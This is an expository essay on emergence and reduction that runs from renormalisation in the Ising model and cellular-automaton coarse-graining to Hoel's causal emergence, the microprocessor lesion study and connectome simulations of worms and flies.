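Doing this to every second spin leaves a row with half as many spins and the same kind of rule. If K starts at 1, it becomes about 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Each coarser row behaves like a hotter one, until neighbours hardly influence each other. This happens for any finite starting K, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. A row of spins is therefore never a magnet above absolute zero, as Ising had already found by another calculation.

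The step involves no approximation, so anyone interested only in the remaining spins can ignore the others without losing information. The average product of two neighbouring spins is tanh K, which is 0.76 for K = 1. For spins two sites apart it is 0.58, and the coarse row gives exactly that value for its own neighbours.

### Why different materials share an exponent

On a square grid each spin has four neighbours, so removing a spin links all four. The coarser grid then has couplings along the diagonals and a coupling among four spins at once, and every further step adds more. Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff worked out a simple approximation in the 1970s. It first moves the couplings of the spins to be removed onto the remaining rows and columns, which doubles the couplings there, and then removes spins as in a single row. The new coupling K′ satisfies tanh K′ = (tanh 2K)².

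| Steps | Single row, K = 1 | Square grid, K = 0.25 | Square grid, K = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

On the grid, a weak coupling fades as it does in the row, but a strong one grows until nearly all the spins agree. In between, at about 0.305, K stays the same. At this fixed point the magnet looks alike at every scale, with patches of aligned spins of all sizes. The corresponding temperature is the critical temperature, below which the grid is a magnet. (Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the critical K at 0.441, so the approximation gets the picture right and the number wrong by almost a third.)

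In 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned an earlier idea of Kadanoff's into a general method that tracks how all the couplings change. Two magnets may start with different couplings, because one has a different lattice or an extra coupling between second neighbours. If both are at their critical temperatures, these differences shrink with every step, and both sets of couplings approach the same fixed point. The number of dimensions and the symmetry between up and down stay the same. This is how renormalisation explains universality. A fluid belongs with these magnets, because a lattice gas in which each cell is either occupied or empty is equivalent to an Ising model.

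The speed at which a magnet moves away from the fixed point determines quantities that can be measured. In three dimensions, a small departure from the critical temperature grows about threefold each time the spacing between spins doubles. A departure of one part in a thousand therefore becomes large after a little over six doublings, so spins influence each other over roughly 80 lattice spacings. This distance varies as the departure raised to the power −0.63 (0.63 is log 2 / log 3). Physicists call such powers critical exponents.

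Laboratories have measured β more often than any other exponent. Just below the critical temperature, a magnet's magnetisation is proportional to the difference between the critical temperature and the magnet's temperature, raised to the power β. In a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows the same law. The fluid measurements in the table come from *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*, and the value for the magnet, a compound of uranium and phosphorus, comes from *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions*.

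| System | β |
|---|---|
| Three-dimensional Ising model, calculated | 0.326 |
| Liquid and vapour, two measurements | 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Mixture of two liquids | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
| Magnet, U₃P₄ | 0.315 ± 0.015 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model, calculated | 0.125 |
| Older theory that averages over all neighbours | 0.5 |

A fluid and a magnet have almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms, yet their exponents lie much closer to each other than to those in the last two rows. The agreement isn't perfect. The two liquid-vapour values differ by several times their stated errors, and *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) lists further fluids at 0.34 to 0.36, with heptane at 0.385. It concludes that fluids may not belong with the Ising model at all. This seems too strong to me on these numbers

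The law holds strictly only in the limit of approaching the critical temperature, so a fit to data from further away gives a different power. Small differences in the power β are also hard to measure. When the temperature gets ten times closer to critical, the density difference shrinks by a factor of 2.1 if β is 0.326 and by 2.3 if it is 0.36. The older theory predicts a factor of 3.2, which is clearly wrong.

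### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) used systems like these to argue about the sciences in general. He accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including our minds and bodies, and thought that most active scientists agreed. But he objected to the conclusion people drew from this, that only those who study the fundamental laws do fundamental work. He also rejected what he called the "constructionist converse of reductionism", the belief that if we can trace everything back to simple laws, we can also start from those laws and work out the world. In his view, "Psychology is not applied biology", because each science needs its own concepts and laws.

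His main evidence is broken symmetry. In a molecule of ammonia, the nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms, but it passes through to the other side and back tens of billions of times a second. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for both sides, and the molecule's lowest-energy state is an equal mixture of the two. The laws are also the same for a sugar molecule and its mirror image, but sugar has so many more atoms that in practice it never turns into that image. A chemist has to specify which of the two forms the molecule has, because the laws do not determine it.

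The Ising magnet works the same way. Turning every spin over leaves the energy unchanged, so a small cluster spends half its time up and half down. A large magnet can reverse only by forming a wall across its whole width, between up and down regions, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the wall's area. If a wall of 10 × 10 spins makes a reversal 10¹⁰ times slower, a wall of 20 × 20 makes it about 10⁴⁰ times slower. In a 1991 column for the American Institute of Physics, Anderson described broken symmetry as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it.

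Anderson's claim is about weak emergence, since he never doubts that the parts and laws determine the rest. The history of the Ising model mostly supports him. Onsager solved the model for the square grid twenty-four years after Lenz proposed it, and the exponents for three dimensions come from numerical work. Experimenters noticed that unrelated materials had similar exponents before theorists developed renormalisation, so the theorists knew from the aggregate facts what to look for. But renormalisation starts from the rule for the spins and works upwards, so construction can succeed once somebody has found the right concepts.

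### Does an infinite magnet refute reduction?

The philosopher Robert Batterman draws a stronger conclusion from the same physics in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) and later papers. He argues roughly as follows.

1. A phase transition is a singularity, a temperature or field at which some thermodynamic quantity jumps or becomes infinite.
2. In a magnet with finitely many spins, every such quantity comes from a finite sum of exponentials, which varies smoothly. A finite magnet therefore has no singularity.
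3. The explanation of universality uses a fixed point, and a magnet at the fixed point has correlations that extend infinitely far.
4. The infinite limit is therefore indispensable. Putting the true number of spins back in would destroy the phenomenon.
5. Since real magnets are finite, the theory of their atoms does not entail the phase transition, and reduction fails.

Jeremy Butterfield, also a philosopher of physics, disagrees. In *Less is Different* (2011), he holds that many examples show both emergence and reduction. A companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), takes emergence to be "novel and robust behaviour" and reduction, much as Nagel did, to be deduction with suitable definitions.

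Nobody disputes the mathematics about finite sums, but Butterfield denies that reduction fails because the infinite limit is indispensable. Letting the number of spins go to infinity is a step in a deduction that begins with the rule for the spins. If the singularity follows from that rule in the limit, then the novel behaviour has been deduced, which is what reduction requires.

He also denies that the phenomenon vanishes when the number of spins is finite. Suppose a magnet of N spins is so cold that they all turn together, and an outside field gives each spin an energy h, measured in units of the thermal energy. The average magnetisation is then tanh(Nh). When h is 0.001, it is 0.10 for 100 spins, 0.76 for 1,000 and over 0.9999 for 10,000. For 100 spins, the magnetisation goes from almost fully down to almost fully up as h rises from −0.03 to 0.03. For 10²⁰ spins, the same change takes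 place between −3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Both curves are smooth, but no instrument could distinguish the one for 10²⁰ spins from a jump.

The dispute depends on how a phase transition is defined. If it has to be a true singularity, no real magnet or kettle has ever had one, so the theory of atoms has not failed to explain anything real. If it is the very steep change that people observe, it follows from the theory of finitely many spins. Butterfield's argument about reduction is therefore the stronger one. Batterman is still right that following every atom of one magnet would not tell us why a fluid has the same exponent. To explain that, we have to show that the differences between the magnet and the fluid do not affect the exponent. This is also a deduction from rules about parts, but it covers many sets of rules at once.

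Butterfield also argues that emergence and supervenience can each occur without the other. A whole supervenes on its parts if it cannot differ without some difference in them. Some philosophers, by contrast, have equated emergence with supervenience without finite definitions linking the two theories. Butterfield's example of emergence without supervenience is quantum entanglement, in which the separate states of two particles do not determine the state of the pair.

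### Rules without a shortcut

The Ising model describes probabilities in equilibrium, so a cellular automaton is a better test of whether people can predict a sequence of events from known rules. Its cells all update at the same moment, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each has the value 0 or 1, and only the cell on either side counts as a neighbour. A cell and its two neighbours have eight possible combinations of values. A rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 "elementary" rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

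For some cellular automata, we can work out a later state without running every step. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so we only need to check those two cells.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, which looks just as simple. Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that their state after a million steps can't be found with much less work than going through all million steps. He sorted automata into four classes. Class 1 settles into a steady state, class 2 settles into periodic or nested patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 has localised structures that move and interact. He conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible, and that irreducibility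 in nature is why people have so much trouble modelling complex systems.

Proofs that no general method can predict a rule's long-run behaviour are rare. The best-known proof for an elementary rule concerns rule 110, which can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. A general method for predicting its long-run behaviour would therefore also predict whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

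The philosopher Mark Bedau built on this idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997), where he reserved the term for large-scale states that people can derive only by simulation. One of his examples is from the Game of Life, an automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable, blinking and gliding pieces with 116 live cells in all. People learned that number by running the rules, even though the rules determine it.

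An advantage of Bedau's definition is that it doesn't require mysterious powers. Its weak point is the word "only", which requires that there be no shortcut to simulation. For most systems, nobody can show this. Nobody had a shortcut for the R-pentomino, for example, but that doesn't show that none exists.

### Predicting a coarser version

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld pointed out that Wolfram's idea seems to leave little hope for an aggregate model of an irreducible system only if we assume that people want to predict every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they went through the 256 elementary rules and looked for coarser automata that would track their behaviour.

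The method is to divide the row into blocks of N cells, replace each block with a single symbol, and find a rule for updating the resulting coarse row. The replacement is valid only if running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks always gives the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running the coarse rule for one step. A choice of blocks and symbols fails if two rows with the same coarse form ever develop into rows with different coarse forms.

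Rule 146 is a good example because its behaviour looks random. A cell becomes 1 only if the three cells centred on it are 001, 100 or 111. A coarser row can be made by replacing each block of three cells with 1 if all three are 1, and with 0 otherwise. This coarse row follows rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. This works because rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row only from five 1s in a row, so longer runs of 1s lose a cell at each end with every step and no new ones can form.

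The prediction is exact for any number of steps, but it covers very little. A run of 21 ones is gone after 11 steps. Once the long runs have disappeared, the coarse row is blank, while the original row is as active as before. Changing a few cells inside a block without changing its symbol can have an effect that spreads without limit in the original row, but the coarse row stays the same.

They found a valid coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and inversions, 16 rules in all. They did not know whether these rules have no valid coarse version or whether a larger search would find one. They tried every assignment of the two symbols only for blocks of up to four cells, because the number of possible assignments rises from 65,534 for blocks of four to more than four billion for blocks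 of five.

Even rule 110, which is a universal computer, has a trivial coarse version that anyone can predict, though the prediction is nearly useless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 counts as 1 and every other block of five cells counts as 0, the coarse row is all zeros from the first step onwards.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the longer account by Israeli and Goldenfeld, contains a more useful example. Rule 184 models traffic in one lane, where each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and record only whether each block contains zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-symbol automaton tracks the empty stretches, the flowing traffic and the jams, but not which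 cell of a half-full block the car is in.

The method can discard two kinds of detail. Some differences between blocks have no lasting effect on anything, so they can be removed without loss. In rule 110 this applies to 6 of the 128 possible blocks of seven cells and to 1,131 of the 4,096 blocks of twelve. Other differences, as in rule 146, strongly affect the individual cells but not the coarse symbols. Replacing a complicated rule with a simple one requires discarding this second kind. These differences are conditionally irrelevant, in Woodward's sense, to the future of the symbols but not to that of the cells, and the condition holds exactly rather than approximately.

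Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that coarse versions should be common. With blocks of two, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two symbols, but the same reduction worked for only about one in 16 million random rules for four symbols. A rule for blocks is not random, because it comes from repeating a short rule many times. Their numerical tests suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, though they have no proof. Some of this evidence comes from trivial cases like the one for rule 110. When they excluded those cases by requiring a more balanced assignment of symbols, the success rate still rose as the rules became more regular.

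They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. It is still an obstacle to knowing the state of a particular cell, and a coarse version of the system can answer only the questions that its symbols can express. For the same reason, Bedau's definition has to apply to one property of a system at a time. In rule 146, for example, the fate of a long run of 1s is easy to calculate, but the pattern around it may well require simulation.

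### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) that, for some systems, a coarse description has stronger causal relationships than the complete one. He calls this causal emergence.

He measures causal strength by effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the average number of bits that the next state gives about the state the experimenter chose. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

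Consider a system with four states, which belongs to a family that Hoel uses. From A, B or C, it goes to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D it always returns to D. If the experimenter chooses all four equally often, the four next states are also equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Part of this is noise. When the choice is A, B or C, which happens three quarters of the time, log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty remain. The effective information is therefore

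2 − ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 0.81 bits

If A, B and C are grouped into a single state, X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D. An experimenter who sets the system to X half the time and D half the time can always tell from the next state which one was set, so the effective information is 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than the complete description scores. With seven mixing states instead of three, the complete description scores only a little over half a bit, and its score approaches zero as more mixing states are added, while the two-state description stays at 1 bit.

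Hoel compares this with error correction. A telephone line carries more information if the sender uses only signals that the noise can't mix up, and X and D are such signals. Grouping can also raise the score in a system without noise. Hoel describes six deterministic logic gates whose grouped version scores 3 bits, while the detailed version scores 2.43 because many of its states lead to the same next state.

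### Kim's exclusion argument

Hoel offers this as an answer to a problem about causes at higher levels. Jessica Wilson, a philosopher, regards it as "the most pressing challenge" to taking emergence as genuine, as *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation* recalls. Its best-known form comes from Jaegwon Kim, who had mental causes in mind. In outline:

- The physical state of a brain fixes its mental state.
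- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Events do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes, like a man hit by two fatal bullets at once.
- Mental states are not identical to physical ones (a view that often rests on multiple realization).

If all of this is true, a thought plays no part in moving an arm, because the neurons are already enough to move it. The same argument applies to the four-state system. Whenever the system is in X, it is in one of A, B or C, and that state is enough to account for what happens next, so X appears to be superfluous.

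Hoel's original theory reached the opposite conclusion. Because the coarse description (X and D) scores higher than the detailed one (A, B, C and D), he attributed the causal power to the coarse description and excluded the detailed one.

### The choice of interventions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this comparison isn't fair. All of the gain comes from changing how often the experimenter chooses D. Choosing A, B, C and D equally often puts the system in X three quarters of the time, while choosing X and D equally often puts it there only half the time. If the experimenter chooses X three quarters of the time, the two-state description also scores 0.81 bits. If the experimenter chooses D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the four-state description also scores 1 bit.

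Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the two experiments makes no sense. If they had to match, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require knowing how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down", which no experimenter knows or needs to know. This is a good reason to treat "up" and "down" equally when studying switches, but it does not show that the switch has causal power that its atoms lack. The higher score means that X and D are convenient things to intervene on.

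Effective information can also favour a poor grouping. Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C. A leads to A or B with equal probability. B goes to C one time in five, and otherwise to A or B with equal probability. C always stays at C. Grouping A and B raises effective information from 0.73 to 0.76 bits. But someone who sets the system to "A or B" can't say how likely it is to reach C in the next step, because the chance is zero from A and 20 per cent from B. The grouping would therefore fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's test, since the difference between A and B is not conditionally irrelevant. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that the original method did not count such errors against a grouping. Later work has added a requirement of accuracy.

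### The revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), later published as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), changed the theory in several ways. Hoel now discards groupings that misrepresent how the system develops. He also divides effective information by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, to remove the advantage it gives to systems with more states. The new score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if every state leads to a single next state that no other state leads to.

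For the four-state system the score is 0.81 / 2 = 0.41, and for X and D it is 1. Hoel still recommends choosing all the states of a description equally often, but says the theory no longer depends on it. In this example, the coarse description does still score higher without that choice. If X and D occur three quarters and one quarter of the time, as in the matched experiment, its score is 0.81, twice that of the detailed description. But both descriptions then transmit the same 0.81 bits. The coarse one scores higher because it could carry at most 1 bit, while the detailed one could have carried 2. The new theory measures how efficiently a description uses its states, and critics who wanted evidence of extra causal power can fairly say they still don't have it.

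*Consilience in Causation* reports that coarse descriptions can also score higher on more than a dozen other measures of causation, and that effective information was the most conservative measure. This makes it less likely that the gain is an accident of one definition, but the measures all penalise noise, so they will all tend to give higher scores to a description that removes it.

The revised theory also gives a different reply to Kim. Hoel no longer says that the coarse description excludes the detailed one. He starts with the complete list of states, merges them step by step, and credits each step with any increase it makes in the score. A system in which many steps contribute has high "emergent complexity". Of two eight-state systems, the one whose gains came mainly from the last merger scored 1.67 bits on this measure, while the one with more structure at the intermediate steps scored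 2.56 bits in the published version (2.07 in the preprint).

The credits depend on the order in which one merges the states, and Hoel leaves combining all possible orders for future work. Checking every grouping is feasible only for tiny systems, because eight states have 4,140 possible groupings and twenty have about 52 trillion.

Woodward's interventionist account is an answer to Kim that does not depend on such a score. On that account, X is a cause of what happens next because changing X to D changes the outcome, and once the system is in X, being in A, B or C makes no difference to the coarse outcome. The detailed states are also causes, and the two descriptions do not compete the way two bullets do.

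The two approaches give different results for the gas of hard spheres. Spheres that follow Newton's laws do not behave randomly. Each state leads to exactly one later state, and no two states lead to the same one. Hoel says that causal emergence disappears under this condition. A complete description of the spheres therefore already has the highest possible score, and density, velocity and temperature cannot improve on it, though they are among the most successful aggregate variables in science. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, nevertheless presents the physics of gases as a typical case of causal emergence, on the grounds that molecules behave randomly while pressure and temperature obey exact laws.

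## A microprocessor and two nervous systems: systems whose wiring is mapped

Like a cellular automaton, a microprocessor is made entirely of known parts that behave in known ways. It also has a job, and its designers can explain how it works. This makes it a good test of the methods neuroscientists use on brains, because anyone can compare the results with the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran this test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

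The map of the microprocessor came from a group called Visual6502, which dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. Neuroscientists call the equivalent map of a nervous system a connectome. Each transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one controls whether current flows between the other two. The map was accurate enough for a simulation to run the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the "behaviour" studied was ten seconds of each game starting up.

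### A Donkey Kong transistor

Neurologists have long learned about brains from injuries. If damage to an area destroys an ability, the area is probably necessary for it. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing the transistor permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
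| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

If damaging a transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, someone might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". On Woodward's account, the transistor is a cause of whether the game starts, but the name is misleading about what the transistor does. Suppose the damage leaves a carry in the chip's adder stuck at zero, so that nothing passes from the fourth binary column to the fifth. The chip still gets 3 + 4 right, but 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs such a sum before its first frame, it is the only one that fails. The transistor does the same thing in every game, and a fourth game might need it too. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program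 on its cartridge, which isn't part of the chip.

An experimenter who could run single sums on the damaged chip would soon notice that the answer is 16 too low whenever a sum needs that carry. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from the lesions if they had controlled the code the chip ran. They used only whole games because nobody can load a test program into an animal.

### Recording every transistor

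They also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's spike rate depends on some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. When they plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, a few transistors were strongly tuned to it. None of the five they show has anything directly to do with brightness. The tuning probably appears because both the transistors' activity and the picture change from one stage of the game to the next.

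In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were very weakly correlated. Yet a model that treats the transistors as independent gives a badly wrong estimate of how often many of them switch at once. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Granger causality, another common method, tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which are small stores for numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results go. In Pitfall, it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

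Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors as weighted sums of six signals. One of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the line that switches between reading and writing memory. They could identify these two only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with.

Sorting transistors by their connections worked somewhat better. In an earlier study of part of the chip, an algorithm found several "types" of transistor, some of which matched real roles, such as storing a bit or inverting a signal. But all the transistors are physically of one type, and a list of roles does not explain how the chip adds.

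### The explanation that engineers have

Electrical engineering students learn a different description of the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit adds them and stores the result. Then the chip fetches the next instruction.

The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder takes one digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two of them are. A few logic gates can compute both outputs, and each gate consists of a few transistors. At every level, the student knows how the outputs depend on the inputs and can then ignore what is inside.

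None of this came from recordings. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, using concepts such as "register" and "adder" that engineers already had. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have been the most obvious help to them, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search the wiring for one.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the comparison is unfair to brains. Engineers keep the layers of a computer separate so that the same program can run on different chips. We therefore shouldn't expect a single transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game. Learning in a brain directly changes the connections between neurons, which seems to make single neurons correspond more closely to the outside world. Researchers can erase specific memories in animals, and they have found neurons that respond to one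 particular actress.

The essay is right that these methods can work better on brains than on a chip. But a unit in the chip can be strongly tuned to something it does not directly help compute, and nobody knows how often this happens in brains. The essay does not claim that neuroscientists' successes thoroughly explain the mechanism.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who developed his scheme with Tomaso Poggio, set out three levels at which someone can understand a machine that processes information.

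| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the chip's adder |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | The sum of two numbers, for example to update a score |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the numbers, and by what procedure does it add them? | Binary digits, added column by column with carries |
| Implementation | What hardware carries out the procedure? | Transistors that switch voltages |

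The 6502 has two ways of adding, so the answer at one of these levels can change while the answer at another stays the same. In its ordinary mode, the chip stores 38 as 00100110 and 45 as 00101101, and their sum, 83, as 01010011. In its decimal mode, it stores each decimal digit in its own four bits, so 38 is 0011 1000 and the sum is 1000 0011. The task and the chip are the same in both modes, but the representation and part of the procedure differ. A map of the transistors includes the circuits for both modes but doesn't show which one a given program uses.

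Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that researchers should pay most attention to the computational level, and compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. The lesion experiment supports him. Jonas and Kording sorted the transistors by game, but the chip's task is to carry out instructions, and the damage makes sense only in terms of that task. Marr's advice is harder to follow with a brain because no designer has written down what each region computes, so a neuroscientist has to propose a task and then find out whether it is right.

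### Fodor's argument from multiple realization

An adder can be a set of transistors, a set of gears or a clerk with a pencil. Jerry Fodor based an argument against reduction on facts like this in *Special Sciences* (1974). In outline:

1. Reducing psychology or economics to physics, in Nagel's sense, requires bridge laws that link each of its kinds to a physical kind.
2. Those kinds have many different physical realizations. Fodor's example is a payment, which people can make with shells, banknotes or a cheque.
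3. The physical side of the bridge law is then a long list (these shells, or that paper, or …) whose members have nothing physical in common. Physics has no laws about such a list.
4. The reduction therefore fails, even though every single payment is a physical event.

Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that Fodor's argument proves too much. Jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested were jadeite, we would learn nothing about nephrite from the tests. Likewise, if the states that realize pain have nothing physical in common, we have no reason to expect a single science of pain to hold for all of them. Kim concluded that reduction should proceed separately for each kind of realizer, for example by reducing human psychology to the workings of human brains. The example of adders gives Fodor some support. Transistors, gears and clerks have little in common physically,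 but they produce the same sums because people built or taught them to.

But this agreement covers only correct answers. What an adder is made of also affects its speed and its mistakes. In the simplest kind of binary adder, adding 1 to 255 takes longer than adding 1 to 254, because a carry must pass through all eight columns. A chip's clock hides the difference by always allowing enough time for the slowest case. The damaged chip above was wrong by 16. A clerk who forgets to carry the one in 38 + 45 gets 73, which is wrong by 10. Anyone who sees these mistakes can guess which adder works in binary and which in decimal.

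Once we fix the two numbers, the hardware is conditionally irrelevant to a working adder's answer, but it still affects how long an adder takes and what mistakes it makes. Fodor's argument is therefore strongest for explaining why a system gets things right. But psychologists often study reaction times, errors and the effects of brain damage, where the realizer matters.

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be models of the mind, because a network might handle "dogs chase cats" without being able to handle "cats chase dogs". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that current networks combine words and ideas much better than earlier ones, and that people are less systematic than the argument assumed. For example, people's beliefs about the world affect whether they judge an argument to be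 logically valid, and the same is true of language models. Griffiths and colleagues still use logic and grammar to describe the mind at Marr's computational level, but they expect neural networks to describe people better at the algorithmic level, partly because the networks depart from the rules in similar ways.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same ones in every animal. John White and his colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, using electron-microscope images of very thin slices of the animal. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* says the diagram left a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. It also says that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

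Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they aimed a beam at one neuron, for half a second or less, and recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, showed a response consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test. The true number is probably higher, since the data for many other pairs were inconclusive about whether a signal passes.

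A signal can travel from one neuron to another through several others, so the number of synapses (contact points) between two cells does not by itself predict how one responds to the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the synapses in the wiring diagram, estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses. Across all pairs, though, R² was below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

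They then adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections missing from the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, so they looked for signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants with defective neuropeptide release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through signals outside the wiring.

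Signals in the mutants agreed better with the wiring than those in normal worms, but the agreement was still poor, so neuropeptides account for only part of the mismatch. The same pair of neurons often behaved differently from one trial to the next, presumably because connections change with the animal's state and history. Some of the mismatch may also come from the methods. The simulation's assumptions could be wrong, and the worms were immobile during the recordings and came from a strain that crawls at no more than a fifth of normal speed. But many pairs that share a direct synapse reliably showed no response, and this finding doesn't depend on the simulation.

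The measured map predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms better than any prediction from the wiring did. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also found that the communities of neurons in the measured map differ from those in a simulation of the wiring, although the two datasets do not cover exactly the same neurons.

### Predicting what a fly will do

Wiring has been much more useful in the fruit fly, whose brain has over 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates 127,400 of these neurons with a simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that returns to its resting value when no signals arrive. Signals from excitatory neurons raise the voltage and signals from inhibitory neurons lower it, in proportion to the number of synapses. If the voltage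 rises 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by about 4.3 millivolts at most, so it takes two such spikes at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The model had only one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. The other electrical properties came from earlier research, and software used the images to predict which chemical each neuron uses to signal.

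The main test of the simulated fly brain was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the simulation's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire every time. When the connection strengths were randomly shuffled, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. This is good evidence that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

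Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched for the same movement. The simulation had predicted it for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also produced the movement. The simulation was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Because only 14 types produced the movement, predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 per cent, but would have missed all 14, while the simulation correctly identified 10. Across all 164 testable predictions, the simulation was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

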